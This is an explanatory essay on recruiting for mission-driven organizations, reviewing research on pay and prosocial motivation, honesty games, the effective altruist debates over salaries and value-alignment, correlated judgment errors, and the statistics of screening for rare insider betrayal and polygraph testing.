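Exam scores and the other traits the researchers measured explained only 44 percent of the difference in visits. The career poster therefore seems to have attracted people with useful qualities that these measures did not capture. An employer that kept the old poster and set a higher exam cutoff would probably not have found the same people.

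### Why the ablest applicants were prosocial in both groups

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by the other options open to applicants, most of whom were farmers. An able person can earn more from farming or trade, but a health assistant's salary doesn't depend on ability. Abler people therefore give up more by taking the job, so those who still apply probably care a great deal about helping.

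Suppose that people who see the community poster value the job, including its prospects, at 300 a month, and those who see the career poster value it at 350. The satisfaction of helping is worth between 0 and 200, depending on the person.

| What a person could earn elsewhere | Satisfaction she needs to apply, community poster | Satisfaction she needs to apply, career poster |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 |
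| 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 | 200 | 150 |
| 550 | Nobody applies | 200 |

Among people who could earn 400 elsewhere, the career poster attracts some who care too little to answer the community poster, which is the effect that officials feared. But the ablest applicants to either poster need the full 200 of prosocial motivation to apply. A panel that hires the ablest applicants from each group therefore gets equally prosocial people from both, and abler ones from the career poster. If it hired at random, it might get less prosocial people from the career poster.

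The Zambian panels put the most weight on ability. Having one of the three best exam scores raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the three most prosocial raised it by only 3 to 7. So the panels could hire prosocial people without being especially good at identifying them.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. As the theory predicts, the gap in prosociality was close to zero among applicants with the best exam scores and larger among those with lower scores, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a constant gap. In addition, more than half of the people qualified to apply were out of work or in unpaid work, so many able applicants may have given up very little.

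Ashraf and colleagues expect a similar result elsewhere only if people know that the job benefits others and the employer can recognize ability. Most importantly, able people must also be able to earn more in other jobs, because otherwise they will apply whether they care about benefiting others or not. A small AI safety nonprofit that pays its engineers half what a technology company would meets this last condition, but an AI company with a sincere mission doesn't if it matches the best offers in the industry.

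### Higher pay in Mexico

The Zambian experiment varied career prospects but not pay. In 2011, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi varied pay when the Mexican government hired 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. At 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites the advertised job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and at another 41 it paid 3,750. Candidates learned the salary when they phoned to register, and 2,254 people then took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation.

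Higher pay attracted better-qualified people. Their previous jobs had paid about 820 pesos more a month, and they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test. They were also slightly more conscientious and emotionally stable. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a standard questionnaire about public service motivation, which includes questions on compassion, civic duty and self-sacrifice. This difference is tiny, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if low pay filtered out less motivated people. Of those offered the job at the lower salary, 43 percent accepted, and the higher salary raised this by 15 percentage points.

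The evidence on motivation is weaker than it looks because candidates filled in the questionnaire during a real selection process, without being told whether their answers would affect the outcome. Those offered more money had more reason to give flattering answers, and may have been better at it because they were more intelligent. Dal Bó and colleagues doubt that misreporting was a serious problem, because candidates signed an honor code and gave contact details for past employers, and because they saw no sign of it in the data.

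The results on past behavior were mixed. About 60 percent of candidates at the low-pay sites said they had done charity work in the past year, and the figure was almost 10 points lower at the high-pay sites. Volunteering rates were nearly the same in both groups. In a hypothetical game, both groups gave away nearly half of 50 pesos. The researchers found no effect of higher pay on two measures of integrity. Higher pay doesn't seem to have harmed motivation much in this experiment, but the claim that it improved motivation depends on what candidates said about their own ideals.

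The researchers also didn't test how the recruits performed, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of antipoverty programs. The experiment shows who applied and who accepted, so it can't tell us whether those people did the job well.

### Higher expected earnings in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She worked with BRAC, a large development charity that was hiring part-time health promoters in rural Uganda. The promoters visit households to give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell products such as soap and painkillers for a small profit. Their earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully describe the pay in very different ways. Some women read that they would earn at least 7,000 shillings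 a month (about $2), others up to 30,000, and others up to 200,000 (about $59).

Advertising higher earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants, according to *Financial Incentives as Signals*, but put off some of the people BRAC most wanted. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that women who had volunteered in health were less likely to apply when the leaflet mentioned high earnings, while women who had never done so were more likely to. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the same leaflets to other women and asked what they thought of the job. About 40 percent of the comparison group thought earning money took priority over social goals, and the high-pay leaflet raised that share by 7 percentage points.

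The low-pay recruits also did better work, including more checks before and after births. After two years, recruits who had read the high-pay leaflet were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. BRAC responded by emphasizing volunteering more and money less when it recruits.

Part of the difference in quitting may have come from disappointment. A woman who joined after reading "up to 200,000 shillings" and then earned 20,000 had a reason to leave even if she cared about health as much as anyone. Ashraf and colleagues note that Deserranno found more quitting among promoters who earned less than they expected. Disappointment can't explain the difference in who applied, because applicants hadn't earned anything yet. The evidence on applicants therefore gives employers a stronger reason to be careful about advertising high pay than the evidence on quitting does.

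### What could reconcile the three studies

One likely reason for the different results is that candidates knew less about the job in Uganda than in Mexico. The Ugandan women knew little about the position, which was partly a sales job, so high earnings made it look mostly like a business. The Mexican candidates already knew that they were applying for a government post in community development. An employer with a well-known mission can probably raise pay without changing what people think the job is for, but an unfamiliar employer that does so risks looking like any other company.

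The size of the difference may matter too. The higher Mexican salary was a third above the lower one, while the largest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost 30 times the smallest.

The Ugandan job was also part-time, averaging about 15 hours a week, and most promoters would have kept their main occupation. An able woman didn't have to give up a better living to take it, so the mechanism that Ashraf and colleagues describe would have had little effect. BRAC also had only two or three applicants for each vacancy, while the Zambian panels interviewed almost five. When an employer has fewer people to choose from, changes in the average applicant have more effect on who is hired.

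Other experiments don't settle the matter. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in Rwandan schools designed to separate the effect of performance pay on who becomes a teacher from its effect on how hard teachers work. In the version published in 2021, performance pay attracted teachers who were less generous in an experimental game but taught at least as well as the others. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* (Voors, Humphreys and colleagues) found that community monitoring and financial incentives mattered in Sierra Leone, while changes to recruitment made little difference. An employer that can't find an advertisement that attracts better people may still be able to influence how the people it hires behave.

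### Dice games as a test of honesty

Researchers in all these experiments were mostly interested in people's desire to help rather than their honesty. Economists often measure honest behavior with a dice game in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and gets more money for a higher one. Nobody can prove that a particular report is false, but long runs of high rolls are improbable. Forty honest rolls total 140 on average, and they should total 170 or more only about three times in a thousand.

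In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) gave a task of this kind to college students in India. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Hiring the most able of those who wanted one wouldn't have screened out the cheaters, because ability and cheating were largely unrelated. The Zambian result therefore may not extend to honesty. An employer that picks the most able applicants may get caring people, because able people have good alternatives, but it won't necessarily get honest ones.

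*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Danish students who wanted to work in the public sector cheated less in a dice game than those who preferred the private sector. The dishonest students cared more about money, which they expected to earn in private firms. The researchers concluded that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates. This is probably the best evidence that modest pay can filter for honesty.

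A plausible explanation for the contrast is that where officials can collect bribes, a government post is worth more to a dishonest person than to an honest one, even if the salary is low. Danish officials have few such opportunities. An AI laboratory may be closer to the Indian case, because its secrets are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments. A modest salary might deter someone who wants high pay, but not someone who plans to sell those secrets.

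To test whether the game predicts behavior at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to nurses employed by the Indian government. Nurses who cheated more were more likely to be absent from work without a valid reason. This is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires, because the researchers observed the absences themselves. But skipping work is common and fairly minor misconduct, so the study can't show whether the game would predict a rare and serious betrayal.

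Employers also can't simply add a dice game to their hiring process. The participants in these studies had little money at stake and no reason to think a job depended on the result. A candidate who suspected the employer was testing her honesty would report an ordinary total, and the most calculating cheaters would be the most likely to recognize the test.

### Believing in the mission and working hard

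Besley and Ghatak's theory also predicts that people work harder for a mission they share. This is difficult to test in ordinary workplaces because committed people may choose employers that also have better managers or more interesting work.

To get around this, Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, assigned people to missions at random. They asked students about their political preferences, then weeks later had them prepare letters for one of the two campaigns in the 2012 American presidential election. Students assigned to the candidate they preferred produced far more than those assigned to his opponent. Paying for each letter raised output mainly among students assigned to the opponent, which fits the prediction that financial incentives matter less for people who already care about the mission.

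The comparison exaggerates what most employers would gain by screening for mission alignment. Opponents of the mission seldom apply, so employers usually choose between a supporter and someone who is indifferent, and the difference in effort between those two is probably smaller. Political mismatch does occur in government, where officials stay on under presidents they oppose (see the next section).

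Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014), in *Pro-social missions and worker motivation*, found that a mission doesn't motivate everyone. In their first laboratory experiment, participants who could choose their job's mission worked no harder than a comparison group who couldn't. In a second experiment, participants chose between a job with their preferred mission and one that was better for them financially. About a third chose the mission, and they worked substantially harder. This supports the idea behind the pay filter, since the people who gave up money for the mission were the ones it motivated. However, they gave up only small amounts, and the experiment was too short to test whether their motivation would last or survive the need to support a family.

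Employers may also be tempted to exploit this kind of motivation. In a laboratory experiment in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (Cassar, 2019), participants playing employers could choose both the pay and the charity that would benefit from the work. Workers put in more effort for a charity they liked, and employers offered them less pay as a result. But most employers were reluctant to go below what seemed fair, so the mission only partly replaced the money.

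All these experiments measured effort, but an employee who works hard for a cause may also hide an embarrassing test result to protect it.

### The salary debate among effective altruists

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many work at nonprofits they founded or fund, including some that focus on AI safety. As these nonprofits became richer and raised salaries, some effective altruists argued that the organizations should keep pay below the market rate.

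Supporters of moderate pay argue that an employee's motives affect many decisions that nobody checks. A researcher who cares less about doing good may study the most interesting question instead of the most useful one. An operations manager may hire people like himself, and after several rounds of hiring the organization could drift from its purpose. Supporters don't generally want staff to struggle financially. One proposal was to pay 80 percent of the market rate for ordinary positions and a smaller share for the best-paid ones, so someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might get $120,000.

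They also point out that candidates can easily learn and repeat what the movement's members believe, while accepting lower pay is harder to fake. The research on faking supports this part of the argument.

Critics reply that a low salary also selects for things the employer doesn't want. Consider three people who accept the same job for $100,000.

| Candidate | Best alternative | Annual cost of taking the job | Other circumstances |
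|---|---|---|---|
| First | $250,000 | $150,000 | Student debt and two children |
| Second | $250,000 | $150,000 | Large inheritance |
| Third | $95,000 | None | None |

Suppose three candidates accept the same low salary. One shows commitment by taking a pay cut that hurts, another takes an equal cut but will hardly notice it, and the third is getting a raise. An employer that looks only at who accepts the salary can't tell them apart. It also misses people as committed as the first candidate who can't afford to apply, such as someone paying for a parent's care. Low pay can therefore fill an organization with people who are either well off or short of better options. It is hardest on experienced candidates, who usually have more to give up and more people depending on them.

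Critics also object that being willing to make sacrifices isn't the same as agreeing with the organization's purpose. Many people would work for little money at a charity without sharing the effective altruists' ideas about which problems matter most, while others accept those ideas completely and still expect a normal salary. An employer that wants people who choose research questions well could test for that directly, for example with a work sample.

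The field experiments suggest that both sides overstate the effect of pay. Higher pay in Mexico and better career prospects in Zambia attracted more capable people with little measurable harm to motivation. These results favor raising pay that is well below the market rate, as long as the organization can judge ability and still pays less than the alternatives. The Ugandan results favor stating the mission prominently and not leading with the salary. But nobody seems to have run such an experiment with highly paid specialists, who can earn over $100,000 a year more at a company than at a nonprofit.

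If sacrifice is informative about motivation, an employer can look for past sacrifices without imposing new ones on everyone. A candidate may have declined a better offer, left a well-paid job, or made donations for years that she can document, and the employer can consider how much she gave up given her circumstances. Some AI companies ask candidates about money in interviews, but answers are easier to rehearse. If a candidate really did turn down better-paid work, the organization doesn't need to underpay her to test her commitment again.

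## Organizations that hire for fit, and the cost of similarity

One argument for moderate pay was that a manager who cares little about the mission may hire people like himself, until the organization drifts from its purpose. Committed employees can also hire people like themselves. That may keep the organization focused on its mission, but it can leave it with staff who all make the same mistakes.

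### Attraction, selection and attrition

The best-known theory of how the people in an organization become more alike comes from the psychologist Benjamin Schneider. In 1987 he argued that the people in an organization fundamentally determine how it behaves, as Jackson and Chung (2008) recount in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. His theory has three steps. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them (attraction). The organization picks applicants with the qualities it wants, often those of its founder and current staff (selection). People who turn out not to fit then leave sooner than the rest (attrition).

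Small preferences at each step can compound. Suppose half the people who could do a job are cautious and half are bold, and each of the three steps favors the cautious by three to two. Cautious staff would then outnumber bold staff 27 to 8, making up 77 percent of the total. If the employer stopped favoring cautious applicants but the other two steps stayed the same, 69 percent of the staff would still be cautious.

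Schneider didn't recommend this. He worried that an organization of similar people would become rigid and stop developing.

### How alike organizations become

The evidence for the attraction step is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test, compared people who had job offers from the same two organizations and chose differently. The two groups differed in need for achievement but in none of the other needs the researchers measured.

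Most tests measure the combined result of all three steps. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, studied about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations and found that personality differed between organizations. According to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European study, the organization accounted for 24 percent of the variation in the managers' scores, or 16 percent after allowing for industry.

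The European study used the same questionnaire, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, with 2,745 managers from 165 organizations, and found much less similarity. On each of the questionnaire's four scales, about 4 percent of the variation or less lay between organizations, which means that two colleagues' scores correlate at only about .04 or less. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the other study's 24 percent may cover all four scales jointly, as figures from this kind of analysis often do. If so, it corresponds to roughly 7 percent per scale.

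Studies that follow people over time can separate the steps. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used German data from 2005 to 2017. People with similar personalities tended to enter similar occupations, and those who differed from others in their occupation were more likely to leave it. People who stayed in similar occupations also became more alike, so work changes people too. But the effects were tiny. For example, the average distance between personalities in 2005, on the study's measure, was 22.85 for two people who both stayed in an occupation until 2009 and 22.90 for one who stayed and one who left.

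These results concern occupations, so the balance between the three steps may be different for employers.

Members of an organization therefore seem to become more alike, but only slightly in personality. Their values may converge more. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) examined the personality and values of the chief executives and 467 employees of 32 organizations, and found some similarity within organizations. None of these studies measured whether colleagues come to hold the same beliefs about their work, which would matter most to a research organization.

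### Start-ups that hired for fit

The most favorable evidence for hiring for fit comes from a Stanford project, led by James Baron and Michael Hannan, that followed young Silicon Valley technology firms until June 2001. The researchers asked founders what kind of organization they had envisioned, and sorted the answers by why staff would stay, whom the firm would hire and how it would control their work. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) describes five common combinations.

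| Founder's model | Why staff would stay | What the firm looked for | Source of control | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Belonging | Cultural fit | Peers | 11 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Current skills | Peers | 49 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Current skills | Formal rules | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Current skills | Direct oversight | 5 |

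The other 70 of the 156 firms matched none of the five. Of the 154 firms with survival data, 28 failed, but none with a commitment model did. Firms with this model also went public at more than three times the rate of firms with an engineering model, after adjusting for industry, revenue and other differences.

The survival record is limited evidence because there were only 11 commitment firms. Even if the founder's model made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance that 11 firms picked at random from the 154 would all survive. The project also sampled only firms that were still in business and had reached at least ten employees, so it missed any commitment firms that had collapsed earlier. The result on going public is statistically stronger, but it depends on the same 11 firms.

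Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, those with a commitment model later grew in market value about 2 percent a month more slowly than engineering firms, though the difference could easily be chance. Star firms, which hired for potential, grew fastest, about 6 percent a month faster than engineering firms.

The study also can't separate hiring for fit from the rest of the commitment model. Staff in these firms were supposed to feel that they belonged and to keep each other in line, and either could have helped the firms survive. The founders used "fit" to mean how well a new person would connect with colleagues, which isn't the same as agreeing with a mission.

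A founder who chooses this model may find it hard to abandon. Firms that changed their model were about three times as likely to fail as firms that kept it, whether or not they also brought in an outside chief executive. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who wrote about the project for Stanford's business school, that bureaucratic models work better as a firm grows but switching to one is dangerous. An organization that hires its first 15 people for how well they get along may therefore have trouble when it needs 500 people and formal rules.

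### Officials who oppose the president

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) measures the harm done by a mismatch between employees and the organization's leaders. The researchers matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then looked at procurement officers, who oversee government contracts. When the presidency changes parties, some officers go from working for a president they agree with to working for one they oppose, and others do the reverse. The researchers could therefore compare the same officer under both conditions, which rules out the explanation that Democrats or Republicans are simply better at the job.

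Contracts ran further over budget and finished later when the officer in charge was mismatched with the president. In the 2021 working paper, Spenkuch and colleagues estimated that a mismatch added 8 percent of the average cost overrun, so if the average contract ran $100,000 over budget, a mismatched officer's would run about $108,000 over. Mismatched officers didn't choose different contractors or types of contract, and the researchers concluded that lower morale was the most likely cause.

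This is better evidence for mission alignment than the start-up study, because the researchers observed real work and an election caused the mismatch. It also shows that the harm from a mismatch can be modest. The mismatched officials managed their contracts somewhat less well, but nothing in the results suggests that they sabotaged them, and career officials didn't leave in noticeable numbers when the other party took over.

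The study also shows a problem with hiring people who agree with the current leaders. A government that hired only the president's supporters would have a mismatched staff as soon as the other party won. A private organization can also change its strategy, and employees who joined because of the old one may then lose motivation, even if they were fully aligned when they were interviewed.

### What interviewers meant by fit

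The studies so far describe what fit might do for an organization if employers could select for it. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) examines what employers select for in practice. Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at top American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months observing one firm's recruiting department.

More than half of them ranked fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. They mostly used "fit" to mean similar hobbies, backgrounds and manners, not shared work values. About four-fifths used some version of a test in which they imagined being stuck at an airport with the candidate. One hiring manager at a law firm rejected an invented candidate with good grades and relevant experience because his résumé listed lacrosse, squash and rowing,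 which she thought wouldn't suit her "rough and tumble" firm. A manager at a more genteel bank picked the same candidate because he played lacrosse.

Interviewers also defined merit by their own histories. A consultant who had been a college athlete ranked the two athletes first among several invented candidates and turned down others who had higher grades and relevant work experience. People who had earned poor grades tended to think that grades mattered less. This helps explain the earlier finding that interviewers' ratings of fit predict job offers while fit calculated from questionnaires hardly does, since the two measure different things.

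The firms hoped that hiring for fit would reduce turnover, and their staff worked such long hours that getting along mattered. But fit counted least where the work involved the most contact with clients and teammates, the reverse of what we would expect if it had been about the demands of the job. Fit came first for 75 percent of interviewers at law firms, where new recruits had the least such contact, and for 40 percent at consulting firms, where they had the most. Interviewers at consulting firms could also judge how candidates solved a business problem. Technical questions seem to have reduced the reliance on fit without eliminating it.

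Rivera didn't measure how well the recruits performed, so her study can't show that these firms hired worse people. She conducted her interviews from 2006 to 2008, and they cover firms whose applicants had already passed a screen for elite universities. "Values" is as vague a word as "fit". A mission-driven employer would presumably say that it cares about values rather than shared hobbies such as squash, but an interviewer with no written standard could easily give the higher score to the candidate who has read the same books as the interviewer.

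### Fit after hiring

People also change after they join, which weakens the case for demanding fit when hiring. In *Enculturation Trajectories*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) analyzed 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of an American technology firm exchanged over five years. They sorted the words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. For each month, they compared the mix of categories in the emails a person sent with the mix in those the person received, and counted a closer match as better cultural fit. Someone who never swears among colleagues who swear constantly would score low even if they all agreed about the work.

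An employee with low fit on this measure had a 46 percent chance of being forced out within three years, four times that of an employee with median fit. But the average newcomer started well below the firm's average fit and reached it within a year. Newcomers who started with low fit and adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed than those who started with high fit and adapted slowly. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the capacity to adapt was at least as important as initial fit.

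The firm strongly emphasized hiring for fit, yet its newcomers varied widely. Either its interviews were poor at detecting fit, or they detected a kind that doesn't show in how people write.

This study measured whether employees kept their jobs, which depends partly on what their colleagues think of them. Someone who writes differently from her colleagues may lose her job because she performs poorly or because they don't like her, and emails can't show which. The study also can't show whether employees who learned to write like their colleagues came to think like them. If they did, an organization could hire people with varied views and lose much of that variety within a year.

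### How shared errors add up

Similar colleagues can work together smoothly and still judge a difficult question less accurately than a more varied group would. Suppose ten researchers each estimate how many weeks a safety test will take, and the organization uses the average. If one is too optimistic because of an easy project last year and another is too pessimistic because of a hard one, their errors partly cancel out. If all ten rely on the same mistaken report, their errors go in the same direction and averaging doesn't cancel them.

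To put numbers on this, let n be the number of judges and s² the variance of each judge's error, meaning the average squared size of the error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the sum of all the errors has a part for each judge and a part for each pair:

ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²

Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so the error variance of the average is

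s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If each judge's error has variance s² and the errors have a correlation of .5, the average of ten judges has an error variance of .55s². The average of two independent judges is more accurate, with an error variance of .50s². In general, the average of n judges whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Correlation between errors | What 10 judges are worth | What 100 judges are worth |
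|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| .1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| .3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| .5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| .8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When people's errors correlate at .5, hiring 90 more people barely improves the accuracy of their average judgment, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share. An employer can therefore gain from hiring people who judge differently, even if each is somewhat less accurate. The average judgment of ten people whose errors correlate at .1 would be more accurate than that of ten whose errors correlate at .5, even if each person's typical error in the first group were 60 percent larger.

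The model assumes that everyone gives an honest estimate and that the organization averages them, but in many organizations one senior person decides. It leaves out the time that people who think differently may need to understand each other. It also assumes that all the judges are trying to answer the same question. A colleague who cares only whether the test finishes before a launch, not whether it is adequate, doesn't add the kind of independent estimate the formula requires.

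The model also doesn't determine how large ρ is. Two people with different hobbies can make identical errors because they trained under the same professor. So the low similarity in personality that the European study found doesn't guarantee independent judgment, and neither does having staff of varied nationalities.

### When varied teams do better or worse

Several studies have found advantages in similarity. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* cites research on 47 military teams, where teams whose members differed more in agreeableness received lower performance ratings. It also cites a study of 152 organizations that linked similarity on four of five personality traits to better financial performance. Both results are correlations, and a firm may be able to pick the people it likes because it is already successful. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every kind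 of difference helps.

An experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), provides contrary evidence. Members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery in small groups, and then a newcomer from their own house or another joined each group. Groups with an outsider named the right suspect more often, although they were less confident and thought the discussion had gone less well.

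The kind of task may explain the difference. A military team has to coordinate, and friction between its members slows it down. A murder mystery has a right answer that a group can miss by agreeing too early. Research on a poorly understood risk seems closer to the mystery, while running payroll or responding to a security breach is closer to the military team's work. The experiment also suggests that a team's own impression of how well it works together is a poor guide to the quality of its conclusions. An interviewer who asks whether a candidate would be pleasant to work with is relying on that kind of impression.

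### The dispute among effective altruists

Effective altruists have argued about value-alignment, which many of their organizations look for in job candidates. In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer argued that strong alignment could harm the movement in the long run.

Cremer argued that because nobody knows how to do the most good, the movement is bound to make mistakes, and its success depends on noticing them. She accepted that people who agree work together efficiently, but they also tend to share assumptions that none of them thinks to question. She thought that other features of the movement made this worse, especially its hierarchy and its members' readiness to defer to people they considered exceptionally intelligent. In the model's terms, deference raises ρ, because ten people who adopt one person's opinion provide only one independent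 judgment.

She also objected that the term was vague. In practice, she thought, being value-aligned meant sharing much of the movement's outlook and ways of thinking, as well as wanting to do good effectively. A candidate could therefore fail a test of values because of their opinions about methods.

One reply is that alignment matters for decisions nobody checks, the same argument made earlier for moderate pay. The study of procurement officers gives this some support. Another reply is that people who share a goal can still disagree fiercely about how to reach it, and effective altruists do disagree about which problems matter most. A critic who rejects the goal may also not help much in choosing between strategies, since her objection applies equally to all of them.

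These replies reasonably defend hiring people who share the goal, but Cremer's criticism was broader, and they don't justify preferring candidates who also share the organization's forecasts, favorite authors and social circle. Her case has a gap too, because it relies on her own impressions of the movement. The dispute depends on how closely effective altruists' errors are correlated, which neither side seems to have measured.

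### Selecting for a goal without selecting for a strategy

Whether an employer can separate the two depends partly on how closely they go together among applicants. Suppose commitment to the goal and belief in the organization's strategy correlate at .5 in the applicant pool, both follow bell curves, and the employer hires the top tenth of applicants. The standard deviation of beliefs among those it hires, compared with that among all applicants, is

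√(1 − .83c²)

where c is the correlation between the employer's score and belief in the strategy, and .83 is a constant for hiring the top tenth.

| What the employer scores | c | Average commitment of those hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average | Reduction in the spread of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the goal only | .50 | 1.75 | 11% |
| General agreement, counting goal and strategy equally | .87 | 1.52 | 39% |

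The employer that scores only commitment keeps most of the variety in beliefs. Scoring general agreement loses much more of that variety and also selects less committed people, because some candidates make up for weak commitment by endorsing the strategy. So even an employer that cares only about commitment has a reason not to reward agreement about methods.

The calculation assumes that employers can measure commitment accurately, and the research on faking suggests that they can't. Commitment to a goal also can't be fully separated from beliefs, since a person who is certain that advanced AI poses no danger can hardly be committed to reducing that danger. But commitment doesn't require particular opinions about how soon the danger will arrive, which research is promising or whether to work with governments.

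For the engineer, this means scoring her commitment on what she has done, not on her view of the organization's plans. The interviewer can separately ask where she thinks the organization is most likely to be wrong. The written standard for that question should reward any specific, well-argued objection, so that a candidate who thinks the main research program is a mistake can get full marks. A candidate could still fake an objection to please the interviewer, but would need to know the subject well to invent a good one.

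No experiment seems to have tested whether such an interview preserves variety, but an employer can check this among its own staff. Before each important decision, staff separately write down their predictions, such as how long a project will take or whether a test will find a problem. After a few dozen outcomes, the employer can calculate how strongly their errors correlate. If the correlation is high, the next hire should be someone who shares the goal but would have made different predictions.

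## Rare betrayals, false alarms and the record of vetting

Serious betrayals are too rare for an employer to learn from its own records which candidates would sell its secrets or empty its accounts. By contrast, employees make enough predictions in a year for an organization to measure how often they are wrong. The rarity of betrayal also changes what a screening result means.

### Screening 1,000 candidates

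Suppose 1,000 candidates have the skills for a job, and 20 of them would at some point seriously betray the employer. A screen flags 70 percent of those 20 and 15 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the rate of betrayal at any AI company, and few real screens are likely to be this accurate.

| | Would betray | Would not betray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 147 | 161 |
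| Passed | 6 | 833 | 839 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About ten out of every eleven flagged candidates are innocent, so a flag never justifies treating a candidate as a suspect. Yet an employer that hires only from those who pass cuts the rate of future betrayers from 2 percent to about 0.7 percent. Whether that is worth the false alarms depends on how many good candidates the employer has. With 20 vacancies, it can turn away 161 skilled people and still fill every job well, but if only three people can do the work, rejecting one of them on such weak evidence is a serious loss.

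Judged by its correlation with betrayal, this screen looks poor. For two yes-or-no variables the correlation is

(s − a) × √(b(1 − b) / (f(1 − f)))

where s is the share of betrayers whom the screen flags, a is the share of other people it flags, b is the base rate and f is the share of all candidates flagged. Here that gives .55 × √(.0196/.1351) = .21. A screen that flagged 161 people and caught all 20 betrayers would still reach only .33, because 141 of the people it flagged would have to be innocent.

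The next table applies the same screen to groups with different base rates.

| Base rate | Flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flagged who would betray | Rate among those who pass | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 54% | 8.1% | .50 |
| 2% | 161 | 8.7% | 0.7% | .21 |
| 0.1% | 151 | 0.5% | 0.04% | .05 |

The screen removes roughly 60 to 65 percent of the risk in every row, while the correlation falls by nine tenths. A validity figure for common misconduct is therefore of little use for judging rare misconduct until someone converts it to the lower base rate. In the hotel study described earlier, an integrity test correlated at .26 with termination, which is higher than .21. But the hotel dismissed half of the workers in that study. The test had failed 43 percent of the dismissed workers and 19 percent of the rest. At a base rate of 2 percent, a test with that accuracy would lower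 the rate among those who pass only to 1.4 percent, and its correlation with betrayal would be about .08.

### Polygraph screening

The US government has long used the polygraph to look for spies among its own staff. The main scientific review of this practice is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which dealt especially with the Department of Energy's laboratories. It gives an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and two different thresholds for failing the test.

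| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| Spies among them | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees among them | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

The second version classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring all 10,000 loyal without testing anybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time. The example also assumes an accuracy of .90, on a scale where .50 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is higher than the National Research Council expected from real polygraph screening.

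*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, called the overall evidence on polygraph testing "scanty and scientifically weak." All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which an examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file yesterday. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether a person has ever revealed classified information, and honest people may not be sure of the answer. Employers screening applicants also have to infer future spying from past conduct of a different kind, such as drug use. Only one field study, which was flawed, directly examined the accuracy of pre-employment tests.

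Spies can also prepare for vetting. Cuban intelligence gave two American recruits practice polygraphs in 1985, according to Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017). One of them, Ana Montes, became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for 17 years.

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees. The council thought the test might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but those benefits depend on people believing that it works. Officials who also believe this may neglect other precautions. The Department of Energy later cut its program from covering more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

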